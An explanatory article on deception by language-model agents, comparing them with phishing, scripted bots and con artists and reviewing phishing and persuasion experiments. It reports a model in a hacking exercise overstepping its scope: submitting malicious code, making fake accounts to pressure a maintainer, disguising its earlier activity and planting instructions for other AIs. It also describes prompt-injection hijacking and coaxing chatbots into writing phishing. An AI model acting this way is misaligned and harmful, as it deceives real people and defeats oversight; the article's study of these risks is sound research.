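# Deception by conversational AI agents: how it differs from phishing and scripted bots, and why people fall for it

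## Online deception before language models, and what an agent changes

Deception by conversational AI agents is the use of programs built on large language models to lead people into false beliefs through conversation. A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and its rivals, is trained on an enormous body of text, which enables it to reply fluently to nearly anything a person types. A language-model agent is a program that uses such a model to pursue a goal over many steps, with some memory of earlier steps and sometimes with tools such as a web browser or an email account. Agents can keep a conversation going for weeks, answer doubts as they arise, and do this with many people at once. These abilities are useful to fraudsters and to companies that want a chatbot to steer users without the users noticing.

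Online deception, including the automated kind, is much older than conversational AI agents. By the early 2010s, deceivers were already using fake profiles and flattery on demand, and targeting very large numbers of people at once. Whether agents give a deceiver any new power depends on whether we compare them with phishing messages, scripted bots or human con artists.

### What counts as deception

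To deceive someone is to cause them to hold a false belief for the benefit of the deceiver or whoever directs the deceiver. A chatbot that gets the date of a battle wrong has made an error but has not deceived its user, because nobody gains from the false belief. Communication researchers who study everyday deceit point out that people often mislead with true information, by leaving out the part that matters, changing the subject or staying vague. A chatbot can likewise deceive an investor using only true statements, by listing a fund's good years and omitting the bad ones.

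In ordinary speech, a deceiver must intend to deceive. Whether a language model can intend anything is a long-running dispute that evidence about victims will not settle, so the definition leaves intent out. This loses little, because any person or company running the machine has the intent, and we can still ask what the victim came to believe and which goal that belief served when no one is running it. Consumer law works in a similar way. In its *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Equitable Relief* (2016) against the owners of a dating site, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, stated that "misrepresentations or deceptive omissions of material fact" are deceptive practices. That wording concerns what the company represented to its customers and includes no test of anyone's state of mind.

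### Phishing, scripted bots and con artists

Phishing is the simplest of the older forms. The sender writes a message that poses as a bank, an employer or a delivery firm, sends it to every address available, and waits for a click, a password or a payment. Spear phishing tailors the message to one person, using details such as a real colleague's name or a real invoice number. A message can reach millions of people at almost no cost, but it has to contain everything the deceiver needs to say. A recipient who wonders why the bank is writing from an odd address gets no answer unless she writes back and a person replies.

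A scripted bot replies with prewritten or template messages and cannot answer messages its script does not cover. One example was CyberLover, a flirting program that appeared in Russian chat forums in late 2007. *Warning sounded over 'flirting robots'* (Fried, 2007) reported a warning from the security firm PC Tools that the program could imitate online flirtation and get people to reveal personal information. The NZ Herald reported that its seller boasted it could chat up ten women at once and get their phone numbers, but denied that it was meant for identity fraud. According to BetaNews' *Seductive Russian chat bot tries to steal your private data* (2007), the program cost $24.95 and was claimed to collect four to six "contacts" in half an hour, storing each in a profile with a photograph, email address and phone number.

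As PC Tools described it, CyberLover was one of the more sophisticated programs of its kind. According to iTnews' *Online love seekers warned of flirt-bots*, the firm told reporters that the program had several preset characters, from "romantic lover" to "sexual predator", and that it recognised what people typed and adjusted its replies. A program of that date most likely did this by matching words against stored patterns, which is still a form of branching script. The claims about its performance deserve little weight because the seller was advertising a product, PC Tools sold protection against such products, and BetaNews found that the seller's website was a front page with links that led nowhere.

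The Ashley Madison case is far better documented, because hackers published the company's files in 2015 and regulators then took it to court. Ashley Madison is a dating site for married people who want affairs. Of the roughly 19 million profiles Americans had created since 2002, the FTC counted 15.8 million as male and 3.2 million as female, yet the site's welcome message promised a new member thousands of women in his city. To make up for the shortage of women, staff created fake profiles using photographs and personal details from accounts that had been idle for a year or more. The company called these "engager profiles" and used them to send men winks, automated replies and stock messages. The FTC counted 28,417 of them on the site in 2014, all but three female, and alleged that customers could not tell them from real members.

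The messages were feeble. Gizmodo's *Ashley Madison Code Shows More Women, and More Bots* lists the opening lines from the leaked source code, which include "hi", "u busy?" and "any body home?", with several repeats. The programmers took more care over timing. According to a comment in the code, the bots should start at random times so that they would not all appear together. On Gizmodo's reading of the leaked database, bots had sent mail to 20 million men and opened live chats with about 11 million. Gizmodo also found 70,572 accounts marked as bots, well over twice the FTC's figure, though the two counts come from different records.

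A message like "any body home?" could lead a man to spend money because a free account let him receive messages, but he had to buy credits to reply. Fortune (2016) reported that, in the company's internal documents, 80 percent of first purchases came from men trying to communicate with a bot. The company therefore got its money before the bot had to answer any questions, so the bot's script only needed to look like the start of a conversation.

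When a real conversation was unavoidable, the company seems to have used people. One bot in the code served customers who had paid $250 for a "guaranteed affair". It apparently opened the chat, urged the man to buy credits and then handed him on to an "affiliate", who Gizmodo thought was probably human. Leaked emails showed that the company paid people to invent women and chat with men, and that it struggled to find staff who could write fake profiles in languages other than English, while its bots had to cover 31 languages. One engineer drafted a scheme, apparently never launched, to pay real women 5 percent of the profit from a man they engaged soon after he bought credits.

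According to a Reuters report in Fortune (2016), the company stopped using fake profiles in the United States, Canada and Australia in 2014 and elsewhere by late 2015, but some Americans were still exchanging messages with foreign bots until late 2015. In December 2016, the operators agreed to pay $1.6 million to settle the federal and state charges, which also covered lax data security (FTC, 2016). The site had earned an estimated $47.4 million in the United States in 2015.

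Unlike the engager profiles, a human con artist can remember the name of a victim's daughter, notice when the victim hesitates, and change the story to suit. Like the bots, he uses a persona, an invented identity with a name, a history and a manner, but his can stand up to weeks of questions. The fraud that depends most on this is romance-baiting, often known as pig butchering, in which weeks of friendly or romantic chat lead up to a fake investment. The con artist is limited by his attention. Each victim takes hours, and someone who runs too many conversations at once starts to confuse details about the victims, so a fraud ring that wants more victims has to find more workers.

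An agent differs in separate ways from a phishing email, a scripted bot and a human con artist. Unlike a phishing email, it can reply, so the relevant evidence is whether people give away more in a conversation than in response to a single message. Scripted bots already had fake profiles, replies and reach, but an unexpected question could end the deception. An agent can answer the question and continue, so the payoff can come weeks later instead of at the first paywall. Compared with a human con artist, an agent may bring no new conversational skill. It could even be somewhat worse at deceiving people and still change online fraud, if one operator can run a thousand conversations in the time that one used to take. Each of these claims needs its own evidence. An experiment in which an agent outperforms a phishing email does not show whether the agent could replace a person.

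### Why people believe a conversation partner

People fall for deceptive agents partly for reasons that have nothing to do with machines. Communication researcher Timothy Levine's truth-default theory holds that people presume others are honest, usually without considering deception, unless something prompts them to doubt it. This habit is sensible because most of what people hear is honest. If one message in a hundred is a lie, someone who believes every message is right 99% of the time but is fooled by every lie. The same arithmetic explains what researchers call the veracity effect. In laboratory studies, people judge honesty well when most of the statements they see are true, and their accuracy falls as the share of lies rises.

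In Levine's account, people start to doubt someone only when something triggers it. The trigger may be an evident motive to lie, a shifty manner, a story that contradicts itself or something the listener already knows, or a warning from a third party. Text chat hides most of a person's manner. A scripted bot still soon raises doubt by giving replies that don't fit the conversation, such as answering a question about its job with a remark about the weekend. An agent that keeps its story consistent for weeks avoids that trigger too. The victim then has only motive, outside facts and warnings to go on, and a patient deceiver can hide the motive until late.

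Disclosure, or telling a person that they are talking to a machine, corrects only their belief about who is speaking. It doesn't help them judge whether the machine's claims are true or who benefits from them.

In the mid-1960s Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote ELIZA, a small scripted bot that picked keywords out of what a person typed and turned them into questions, in the style of a psychotherapist. Weizenbaum later recalled that his secretary, who had watched him work on it for months, asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it alone. The ELIZA effect, named after the program, is the readiness to read understanding and feeling into a machine's output. It is a form of anthropomorphism, the broader habit of crediting machines with human feelings, understanding or motives. Nobody had lied to the secretary about what ELIZA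 was, and people in later tests seldom mistook it for a human being, so the effect does not depend on believing that the machine is a person.

Clifford Nass and Youngme Moon made a sharper version of this point in a 2000 review of their experiments. People who had worked with a computer rated its performance more kindly when that same computer asked for the rating than when a different one did, as if to spare its feelings. They also revealed more about themselves to a computer that had first offered "personal" information about itself. When asked, people generally denied that they would ever treat a computer as a person. Nass and Moon concluded that people respond this way without believing the machine is human, because social cues such as words, turn-taking and a role trigger social habits that people apply without thinking. If that is right, disclosing that an agent is a machine has a weakness,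 since disclosure works on what people believe and the habits don't depend on that belief.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output with too little checking. Psychologists first studied it in settings such as aircraft cockpits. People who have an automated aid miss problems that the aid fails to flag, and they sometimes follow its wrong advice even when the readings in front of them contradict it. The ELIZA effect and the findings of Nass and Moon help explain why someone might warm to a machine as though it were a friend, whereas automation bias can lead the same person to trust it because it is a machine, and so presumably accurate and with nothing to gain.

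All of this predates language models. Levine's theory is based on how people judge other people, and Nass and Moon studied desktop computers that displayed lines of text. The habits seem likely to carry over to a fluent agent, perhaps in a stronger form, but experiments need to test this. Those experiments also need to measure trust separately from compliance, which is doing what the conversation partner asks, such as installing an app. Someone can rate a stranger as fairly trustworthy and still refuse to install the app, or install it while feeling uneasy.

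### Four arrangements

Agents can end up deceiving people in several ways, and what the victim is wrong about differs from one to the next.

In the most familiar arrangement, the agent poses as a person. Everything else in the deception, including the friendship and the investment tip, depends on the victim believing that the agent is human. Phishing, the engager profiles and romance-baiting by humans are earlier forms of the same approach, since each depends on a false identity. Disclosing that the speaker is an AI would help most here, so a deceiver would avoid it.

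An open chatbot with a hidden aim is presented as a machine, but its operator conceals the goal it has been given, such as pushing a product or collecting personal details. The user knows she is talking to a machine but is mistaken about its purpose. Truth-default theory would predict that she is likely to be deceived, since the operator hides the motive that might have made her doubt what the chatbot tells her.

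A hijacked assistant misleads its own user. An attacker corrupts what the assistant reads, remembers or does, for instance by hiding instructions in a web page, and the assistant then passes the falsehood on. Researchers call this agent-mediated deception. The attacker never has to contact the victim and exploits the trust the victim already has in the assistant, so automation bias probably explains much of why people fall for it.

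An agent can also deceive without anyone telling it to, as happened in July 2026. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, had given several models, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, a hacking exercise in which they had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had left their internet access on and switched off the developers' safeguards against hacking. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of the exercise in 9 of its 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, as AISI (2026) summarised it, the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer, who decides what goes into the project, to accept it. The fake accounts were a means of finishing the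 task. AISI's *Incident Report* records that the agent had researched the project's maintainers, and that after a public challenge it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also planted instructions for other AI systems to pick up, so the incident overlaps with the hijacking of assistants. A human maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no real-world harm. Constantin's *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (2026) reported that a mistake in the instructions had declared the intended solution off limits, which may have pushed the model towards other routes, although AISI saw such conduct in some runs where the instructions were sound. AISI cautioned that these were a few events under very specific conditions and that it could not yet judge how likely they are elsewhere.

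Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, replayed the episode in a simulation to test whether the model meant to deceive a real person. They took the model's own summary of its work, added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real outsider, and let it continue. Once they had added about four, Mythos 5, when asked directly, answered more often than not that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. Yet it continued the attack in every sample, even with all 16 added. When the researchers added a section explicitly instructing it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. In its written reasoning, the model often described the maintainer as simulated, on poor grounds. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained an instruction file for an AI coding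 assistant, but a human who uses such an assistant would leave the same file. Six of the seven models compared often attacked in situations where, when asked, they answered that doing so would cause real harm.

The model's answers suggest that it had the facts right. Its reasoning often suggests it believed the whole situation was staged, but it behaved much the same whether or not it believed this. If deception requires intent, this evidence doesn't settle whether the model attempted it. The accounts still presented people who did not exist, and a maintainer who believed in them would have held a false belief that advanced the agent's task. That makes it attempted deception under the definition. However, AISI directed the agent and did not want it to deceive anyone, so "benefit" has to mean progress towards the agent's goal, whether or not any person gained.

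## Phishing emails written by language models

A phishing email involves no conversation, so it provides a baseline for comparison with conversational agents. A language model can improve the wording, tailor the message to the recipient, or save the sender work. Experimenters usually report the outcome as a click rate, the share of recipients who open the link.

### A tie with human experts in 2024

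Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, tested whether a program could carry out every step of spear phishing. They recruited 101 people in and around universities, who stated their affiliation and field and expected to receive "targeted marketing emails". They randomly assigned the participants to four groups and sent each person one email.

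The first group got a generic scam email, which the researchers had toned down until email services stopped blocking it. The second got an email written by human experts, inviting students of any discipline to apply for research posts. For the third group, an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o searched the web for each person, usually read two to five sources, and compiled a profile of their interests, projects and colleagues. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet then wrote an email based on the profile. The fourth group's emails came from the same process, but a person could correct the research or the text before sending them.

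The click rate was 12% for the generic email, 54% for both the human experts' email and the automated emails, and 56% for the automated emails with human help. The helpers changed the text of 48% of the emails, mostly by only a word or a few words, and corrected the research in 8%. By the researchers' own scoring, the automatic research was accurate and sufficient for 88% of targets. For another 8% it found the right person but little useful information, and for 4% it profiled the wrong person. The search was easier because participants had given their affiliation and field on the sign-up form, which is often enough to tell apart two people with the same name.

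The experts wrote one well-targeted email for all 25 or so people in their group without researching any of them, while the program based each message on a personal profile. The tie therefore does not show that the program could match a person who had studied each target. The groups were also so small that the experiment could have missed a real difference of 20 percentage points in either direction.

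The result was still a change from the previous year. In *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023), an experiment with 112 participants, emails written by GPT-4 had click rates of up to 44%, compared with up to 79% for emails people wrote using expert rules. Models have improved a great deal since 2024, but later field trials do not show them steadily overtaking human writers.

### Better wording

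*Lateral Phishing with Large Language Models* (Bethany, Galiopoulos and colleagues, 2024) describes the cleanest test of wording alone, run at a large American university. The researchers gave GPT-4 and a communications professional the same instructions for three emails: a request from a supposed supervisor, an offer of glasses for a coming solar eclipse, and a job offer. They then edited the professional's drafts to match GPT-4's in sender, subject, urgency and degree of personal detail, but left the style alone. The university's security team sent the emails to 9,129 employees as a phishing exercise. Overall, the two sets of emails were about equally effective, although GPT-4's eclipse email did clearly better than the professional's.

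*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from a trial on 7,741 employees of the Technical University of Braunschweig in Germany. Of the people sent a generic email written by GPT-4o, 3.7% clicked, compared with 4.1% for one written by a human. This is a looser comparison, because the model's email invited people to a survey and the human's asked them to deal with a password. *The Impact of Emerging Phishing Threats* (Weinz, Zannone and colleagues, 2025) describes simulations in three organisations. According to Czybik and colleagues, click rates in those simulations exceeded 30% in some cases, particularly in smaller companies, and the model-written emails sometimes did better than traditional ones.

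A competent human writer could therefore already achieve most of this gain without a model. Language models mainly help fraudsters who write badly or do not know the victim's language. The review *SoK* (2025) reports that model-written phishing has fewer of the spelling and grammar mistakes that used to give such emails away. Three former forced labourers from scam compounds in Southeast Asia told Reuters they had routinely used ChatGPT for tasks including translation.

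They spoke to Reuters for *We set out to craft a phishing scam*, a September 2025 investigation that also tested chatbot-written emails on older people. Reporters asked six popular chatbots for phishing emails aimed at the elderly. Most refused when the request made the fraud plain, but they complied after mild persuasion or a cover story. The reporters then read dozens of emails from five of the chatbots and picked the nine that seemed most likely to deceive. Fred Heiding of Harvard, who had led the 2024 experiment, sent one to three of these to each of 108 volunteers from a seniors' community and a computer club in California. The volunteers had agreed to take part in a study of email behaviour.

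Twelve of the 108 volunteers clicked, or about 11%. Reuters compared this with a figure from the security firm Proofpoint, whose clients had sent their own employees millions of test emails, 5.8% of which fooled the recipient. However, the 11% is a share of people, while the 5.8% is a share of emails. Heiding and Lermen (2025) report in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* that the volunteers received 268 emails in total, 12 of which succeeded. That is 4.5%, slightly below Proofpoint's rate.

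No volunteer received a human-written email, so neither figure shows whether the chatbots wrote better phishing than a person would have. The reporters also used their own judgement to choose the best nine of several dozen drafts, and a human writer's drafts would probably have benefited from the same selection. On the other hand, Heiding and Lermen point out that the volunteers may have been unusually careful because they knew they were in an email study and got several messages within a few days. The test does show that ordinary chatbots would write phishing emails in 2025 and that some older people would click on them.

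### Tailoring to the person

The Braunschweig trial is more informative about tailoring than the 2024 experiment, because its human writer researched each target. Starting with only an email address, the program entered it into a search engine and downloaded the first five results. Language models then extracted details about the person, wrote a profile, chose a suitable invented sender and composed the email. A senior researcher with experience of phishing did the same job by hand for 100 randomly chosen employees, using the same information, with five minutes to read about each person and two minutes to write.

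The automated emails had a click rate of 10.0%, compared with 24.2% for the researcher's. The human figure comes from one writer and only 99 delivered emails, but the gap is too large to be explained by chance. However, the models were weak. The researchers used small open models that ran on their own hardware, both for privacy and because a careful attacker might avoid commercial services. ChatGPT produced better profiles when they tried it on a few consenting people. Heiding and colleagues had used a stronger model, but the human email in their experiment was written without research on individual recipients, so neither experiment compared a strong model with a person who had studied the target.

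Czybik and colleagues probably overstate the effect of automated tailoring when they write that it "almost triples the click rate" of generic phishing. Only employees with some public information online could receive a tailored email, while most of the generic emails went to employees with none, and the two groups may differ in how readily they click. The researchers also sent generic emails to a random sample of the employees with public information. The click rate in this sample averaged roughly 6%, ranging from 3.3% to 7.6% by subgroup. Among employees with public information, tailoring therefore raised the click rate by a factor closer to two than to three.

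Tailored emails also worked worst on the people the program knew most about. In the third of targets with the longest profiles, 6.3% clicked on tailored emails, hardly more than the 5% to 6% who clicked on generic ones. In the other two thirds, the rate for tailored emails was above 12%. Czybik and colleagues suggest that the models paraphrased long profiles more freely, losing the concrete details that make an email convincing. Their measurements somewhat support this, but some of the differences are tiny. For example, the typical email reused 17% of the profile's words in the group with the longest profiles and 18% in the others.

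Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at which personal details make phishing emails more persuasive in *Engineered Persuasion*. They asked 180 working adults in the United States about their job, their duties, a co-worker and a shared project, then had GPT-4o write emails for each person using progressively more of this information. Participants said they would open the link in 31.9% of cases when the model was given only their workplace, and in 43.0% when it was given everything, including the co-worker's name. Participants knew that the emails were simulated phishing, so these percentages don't show how often people would open such links in a real inbox.

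Participants wrote that an email was convincing when its details matched their routines and suspicious when details were wrong or vague. One participant received an email about lesson plans but never wrote any. Another would have expected a shared document to arrive through Microsoft Teams. Each added detail therefore gives the sender another chance to make a mistake, which the sender of a fixed text cannot explain away as someone in a conversation could.

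A thesis at Utrecht University, *Impact of AI Personalization on Email Clicks and Conversions*, found something similar in a phishing simulation at a professional services company. Emails tailored to the organisation got more people to complete the requested action than emails tailored to the individual, perhaps because too much personal detail made people suspicious. Both did better than the company's earlier generic emails, although other changes since those campaigns could have affected the comparison. The thesis found no significant difference between GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini, which is some evidence against the idea that a better model would have matched the human writer in Braunschweig.

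Skilled people have always been able to tailor emails, and the best direct evidence suggests they still do it better than a small model. In principle, neither tailoring nor good prose requires a language model.

### What a click measures

A click does not show that someone believed the message, and it is several steps away from a loss. One volunteer in the Reuters test, an 85-year-old retired physician, clicked on an offer of discounts he did not need and could not explain why. He had come much closer to losing money the previous Christmas, when he gave his card details to a real scam about delivery fees, but his bank blocked the $200 charge.

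Some people drop out at each step between clicking a phishing link and losing money. Bethany and colleagues cite earlier research on real phishing campaigns, in which at least 7.42% of visitors to the fake pages gave up their credentials and later suffered a fraudulent transaction. Heiding and colleagues thought there was no credible estimate of how often a click earns a phisher money, so they used conversion rates from ordinary online marketing, which ranged from 0.6% to 7.9% depending on the industry. At those rates, 1,000 expert emails with a 54% click rate would produce between 3 and 43 paying victims. The same number of generic emails, with a 12% click rate, would produce about 9 at the highest conversion rate, more than the expert emails would at the lowest. A higher click rate therefore means more harm only if the later steps succeed equally often.

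For an organisation, a click rate can also understate the danger, because one compromised account may be enough to let an intruder into the network. Much depends on whether someone reports the email. In the survey by Francia and colleagues, participants who would not have clicked chose to report the email in 37% of cases when it mentioned only their workplace, but in 28% when it drew on everything the model knew. More of them would have deleted it instead, which protects only the recipient.

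Click rates from different experiments are also hard to compare. The 54% in 2024 came from volunteers who expected marketing emails about their field, and the 10% in Braunschweig came from employees whose university had told them a phishing exercise was coming, so the difference is little evidence of the quality of the emails. Studies that only collect opinions provide even weaker evidence. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), models wrote emails using public social media data. Participants rated the emails as realistic and not very suspicious, but the study did not test whether the intended targets would click.

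### Less labour

Only the third gain depends on language models. Heiding and colleagues timed themselves doing the program's work by hand for four targets. Research took about 23 minutes per person and writing another 10. Checking and correcting the program's drafts took under three minutes per email, and without a checker the only expense was about four cents in fees. In Braunschweig, the human writer, working under time pressure, took seven minutes, compared with 45 seconds of computing on a single graphics card, which cost less than three cents.

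These times overstate the program's advantage, because the human's emails had a higher click rate. The automated emails in Braunschweig drew 330 clicks. At the human's click rate of 24%, a person would have had to write about 1,360 emails to match that. At seven minutes each, this would take roughly 160 hours of skilled work. The program needed about 41 hours and ran unattended. It could also have finished sooner on more machines, whereas speeding up the manual work would have required more people.

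Language models save hardly any labour in generic phishing, since one template serves a million recipients, and inserting a name and an employer from a database doesn't require one. But tailoring an email further used to require a person to read web pages about the recipient, work out which parts concerned the right person and choose a story that would suit them. Phishers therefore had to choose between reaching many people and knowing something about each. A language model largely removes the need to choose, even when it writes worse emails than an expert.

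However, a program that only writes emails saves no work after the victim clicks. If the fraud then requires answering the victim's questions, a person has to answer all of them.

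## Conversation compared with a one-way message

A program that can reply may persuade people who would have ignored a single message. Researchers cannot ethically defraud volunteers to test this, so most of them study political opinions instead, asking people how much they agree with a policy before and after a chat. This method lets them vary one feature of the conversation at a time, but changing someone's view of a policy is not the same as deceiving them.

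### What a reply adds

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest set of experiments, in which 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 language models. Each participant rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, chatted with a model instructed to persuade them, and then rated the statement again. The chats averaged seven exchanges and nine minutes. The persuasive effect is the difference between these participants' final ratings and those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

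Some participants instead read a 200-word persuasive message from the same kind of model. A conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o moved opinion 2.9 points (41%) more than its written message did, and a conversation with the later GPT-4.5 moved it 3.6 points (52%) more. The written message alone therefore moved opinion by about seven points. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

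Some of the extra three points could come from the length of the text rather than the model's ability to answer doubts, because the model wrote far more in seven replies than in one 200-word message.

At least one study found no gain from conversation. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) compared several kinds of political message and, according to *How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion* (Petrova, 2026), found that neither customised messages nor conversations with a chatbot worked better than a single basic argument. A small study can easily miss a gap of three points on a 100-point scale, so the bigger experiments deserve more weight, but even they found only a modest gain.

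*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) extended the comparison beyond politics and Britain. The Google DeepMind team recruited 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India. Some discussed public policy, finance or health with the company's Gemini 3 Pro model, while others turned over information cards on the same topic. Both the model and the cards favoured one side. The model changed people's beliefs and their behaviour, which was measured with tasks that included committing money. Results differed between topics and countries, so figures from British political chats may not hold for investment advice in India, for example. The model's use of manipulative tactics did not consistently predict whether it succeeded.

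### Facts, training and size

The 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues also measured how much other changes added to the effect on opinion.

| Change | Extra shift in opinion (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Conversation instead of a 200-word message | 2.9 to 3.6 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Training open models to persuade | 2.3 |
| Training commercial models to persuade | 0.6 |
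| Ten times as much computing to train the model | 1.6 |
| Tailoring to the person | 0.4 |

A model's size mattered less than what developers did after its initial training. Two versions of GPT-4o, of the same size but with different later training, differed by 3.5 points, slightly more than the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing.

To make models more persuasive, the researchers trained a second model on tens of thousands of earlier conversations to predict which of several draft replies would shift opinion most. This raised the effect of a small open model from about six points to nine, making it at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. A deceiver therefore doesn't need access to the largest commercial models or a way past their safeguards.

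The researchers gave the models one of eight persuasion strategies. Telling a model to supply facts and evidence worked best, moving opinion by 10.6 points compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. Some techniques from political psychology, such as recasting an argument in terms of the listener's moral values, did worse than the plain instruction. Each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with 0.3 more points of persuasion, and the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasion between conditions.

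More persuasive settings also tended to be less accurate. Of the 466,769 claims checked, 81% were accurate, but the newer GPT-4o's share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62% when it was told to use facts. In the most persuasive combinations of model, instructions and training, about 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with an average of 16%.

After accounting for the total number of claims, the researchers found no sign that the inaccurate claims themselves made the models more persuasive. They also told one model to make up information, and it became no more persuasive. That was a weak test, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. This evidence suggests that making a model produce many facts leads it to produce more false ones as a side effect.

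### Why studies of tailoring disagree

Tailoring added only 0.4 points on average in these experiments, and no method of tailoring added more than one point. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) seemed to find a much larger effect in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*. They had 900 people debate a set topic for about ten minutes against either another participant or GPT-4. In half the debates, the opponent received six facts about the participant: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation.

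When GPT-4 had those facts, the odds that people came to agree more with its side were 81% higher than when they debated a human who lacked them. Without the facts, GPT-4's odds were 22% higher than the human's, a difference too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Human opponents were not detectably more persuasive when they had the same facts.

The 81% figure comes from comparing GPT-4 with the six facts to a person without them, so it combines the effect of tailoring with the effect of using GPT-4 instead of a person. To isolate the effect of tailoring, we need to compare GPT-4 with and without the facts. The original article reported a statistically significant difference between those two conditions, but the calculation contained an error. In their *Author Correction* (2026), Salvi and colleagues estimate that tailoring increased the odds by 49%, with a 95% confidence interval from a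 3% decrease to a 128% increase. They now state that this comparison cannot establish that tailoring gave GPT-4 an additional advantage.

Most of the disagreement therefore disappears. The debates had only 150 pairs for each combination of opponent and information, too few to tell whether tailoring has a large effect, a small one or none. The much larger political experiments suggest that the effect is small.

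The two designs could still produce different effects. Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage, so it could not present many facts. When there is room for only one argument, choosing one that suits the listener may matter more. However, they found little difference in wording between GPT-4's texts with and without personal information. Such measures could miss a change in which argument it chose.

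Studies also mean different things by tailoring. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) notes that they range from using a person's stated preferences to using demographic data, which might explain the conflicting results. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) argues that researchers should ask which kind of tailoring works and by how much, since a tailored approach has more options than an untailored one. Small studies that combine tailoring with other changes cannot answer this. For example, Timm, Talele and Haimes (2025), in *Tailored Truths*, found that a model using both personal data and invented statistics in a live debate was more persuasive than static arguments by people, but the study had only 33 participants and cannot show which of these differences mattered.

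Tailoring helped the phishing emails in the Braunschweig trial considerably more, where it somewhat less than doubled the click rate among comparable employees. One likely reason is that an email gets a single attempt, so the sender has to guess in advance what will interest the recipient. A chatbot can adapt to what the person types even without a profile, so having one adds less.

### Machines against skilled persuaders

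*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested whether skilled people could persuade as well as a model in a text chat. The human persuaders included ordinary online workers, the best performers from a persuasion tournament, canvassers from a British fundraising firm and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, were paid for about eight hours of research and could win up to £1,000. Models still moved opinion 4.6 points further than the debaters, 5.9 further than the canvassers and 8.2 further than the ordinary workers.

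The models' advantage seems to come from how much information they give. Their replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers made a model write at roughly the debaters' length and speed, its checkable claims fell from about 37 to about 12 per conversation, and its lead over debaters who had returned for extra coaching fell from 4.1 points to zero.

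An agent that poses as a person cannot send 300 words in a second without arousing suspicion. If it slows down to avoid detection, it probably loses most of its advantage over a skilled human, though matching a champion debater would be more than enough for most frauds. A chatbot that openly presents itself as a machine does not need to slow down.

Among participants who returned five to ten months later, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Frauds that need only one payment would not depend on a lasting effect, and a deceiver who stays in touch can keep repeating the argument.

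### Arguing for false answers

A policy opinion is usually neither true nor false, so changing one need not involve deception. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, instead used quiz questions with checkable answers. They assigned 888 people to take a ten-question quiz, either alone or while chatting with a persuader, who was either another participant or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the researchers privately told the persuader to argue for either the right answer or the wrong one. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned it for getting their assigned answer chosen. Quiz takers knew that their partner might be a person or an AI, and that its input might not help them.

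People working alone got 70% of the questions right. Accuracy fell to 62% when a paid human argued for wrong answers and to 55% when Claude did. Claude was also better than humans at steering people towards right answers, but by a smaller margin. In a follow-up, DeepSeek v3 got people to choose the wrong answer in 35% of cases, compared with 28% for humans on the same types of question. This comparison is less reliable because the human figure came from the earlier experiment.

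Claude's lead began at about 13 percentage points and shrank by about one point with each question. The decline appeared only when Claude argued for wrong answers. Quiz takers who had stayed confident of the right answer despite Claude's argument against it then chose the answers Claude favoured 61% of the time, down from 73%. Human persuaders saw no such drop. This fits Levine's account of what triggers doubt. A deceiver could avoid the problem by saying nothing checkably false until a lie would serve its purpose.

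Conspiracy theories are a harder test than quizzes, which involve beliefs that people hold lightly. In the four experiments reported in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans each chose a conspiracy theory they felt unsure about and discussed it with a chatbot that argued either for or against it. Fact-checking software rated 91% of the chosen theories as false.

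In the first experiment, a version of GPT-4o without safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points out of 100 when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against it. The ordinary version had similar effects in both directions, so its safeguards made little difference. People also rated the chatbot that promoted the theory as more informative and collaborative than the one that debunked it. This may be because they had chosen theories they found partly credible, and the promoting chatbot agreed with them.

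The researchers then told the ordinary GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. When it argued for conspiracies, the share of its claims that were clearly false fell from 23% to 6%, and its effect on belief fell from 11.9 points to 4.6. Its debunking remained about as effective as before.

This seems to contradict the finding that made-up information did not help a model argue about politics. The results probably differ because of what the models had to argue for. True facts support either side of most policy debates, so a model loses little by sticking to them. Far fewer support the claim that a government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour, so a model that cannot invent evidence has little to draw on. The same would apply to a fake investment scheme. Accurate claims still raised belief somewhat.

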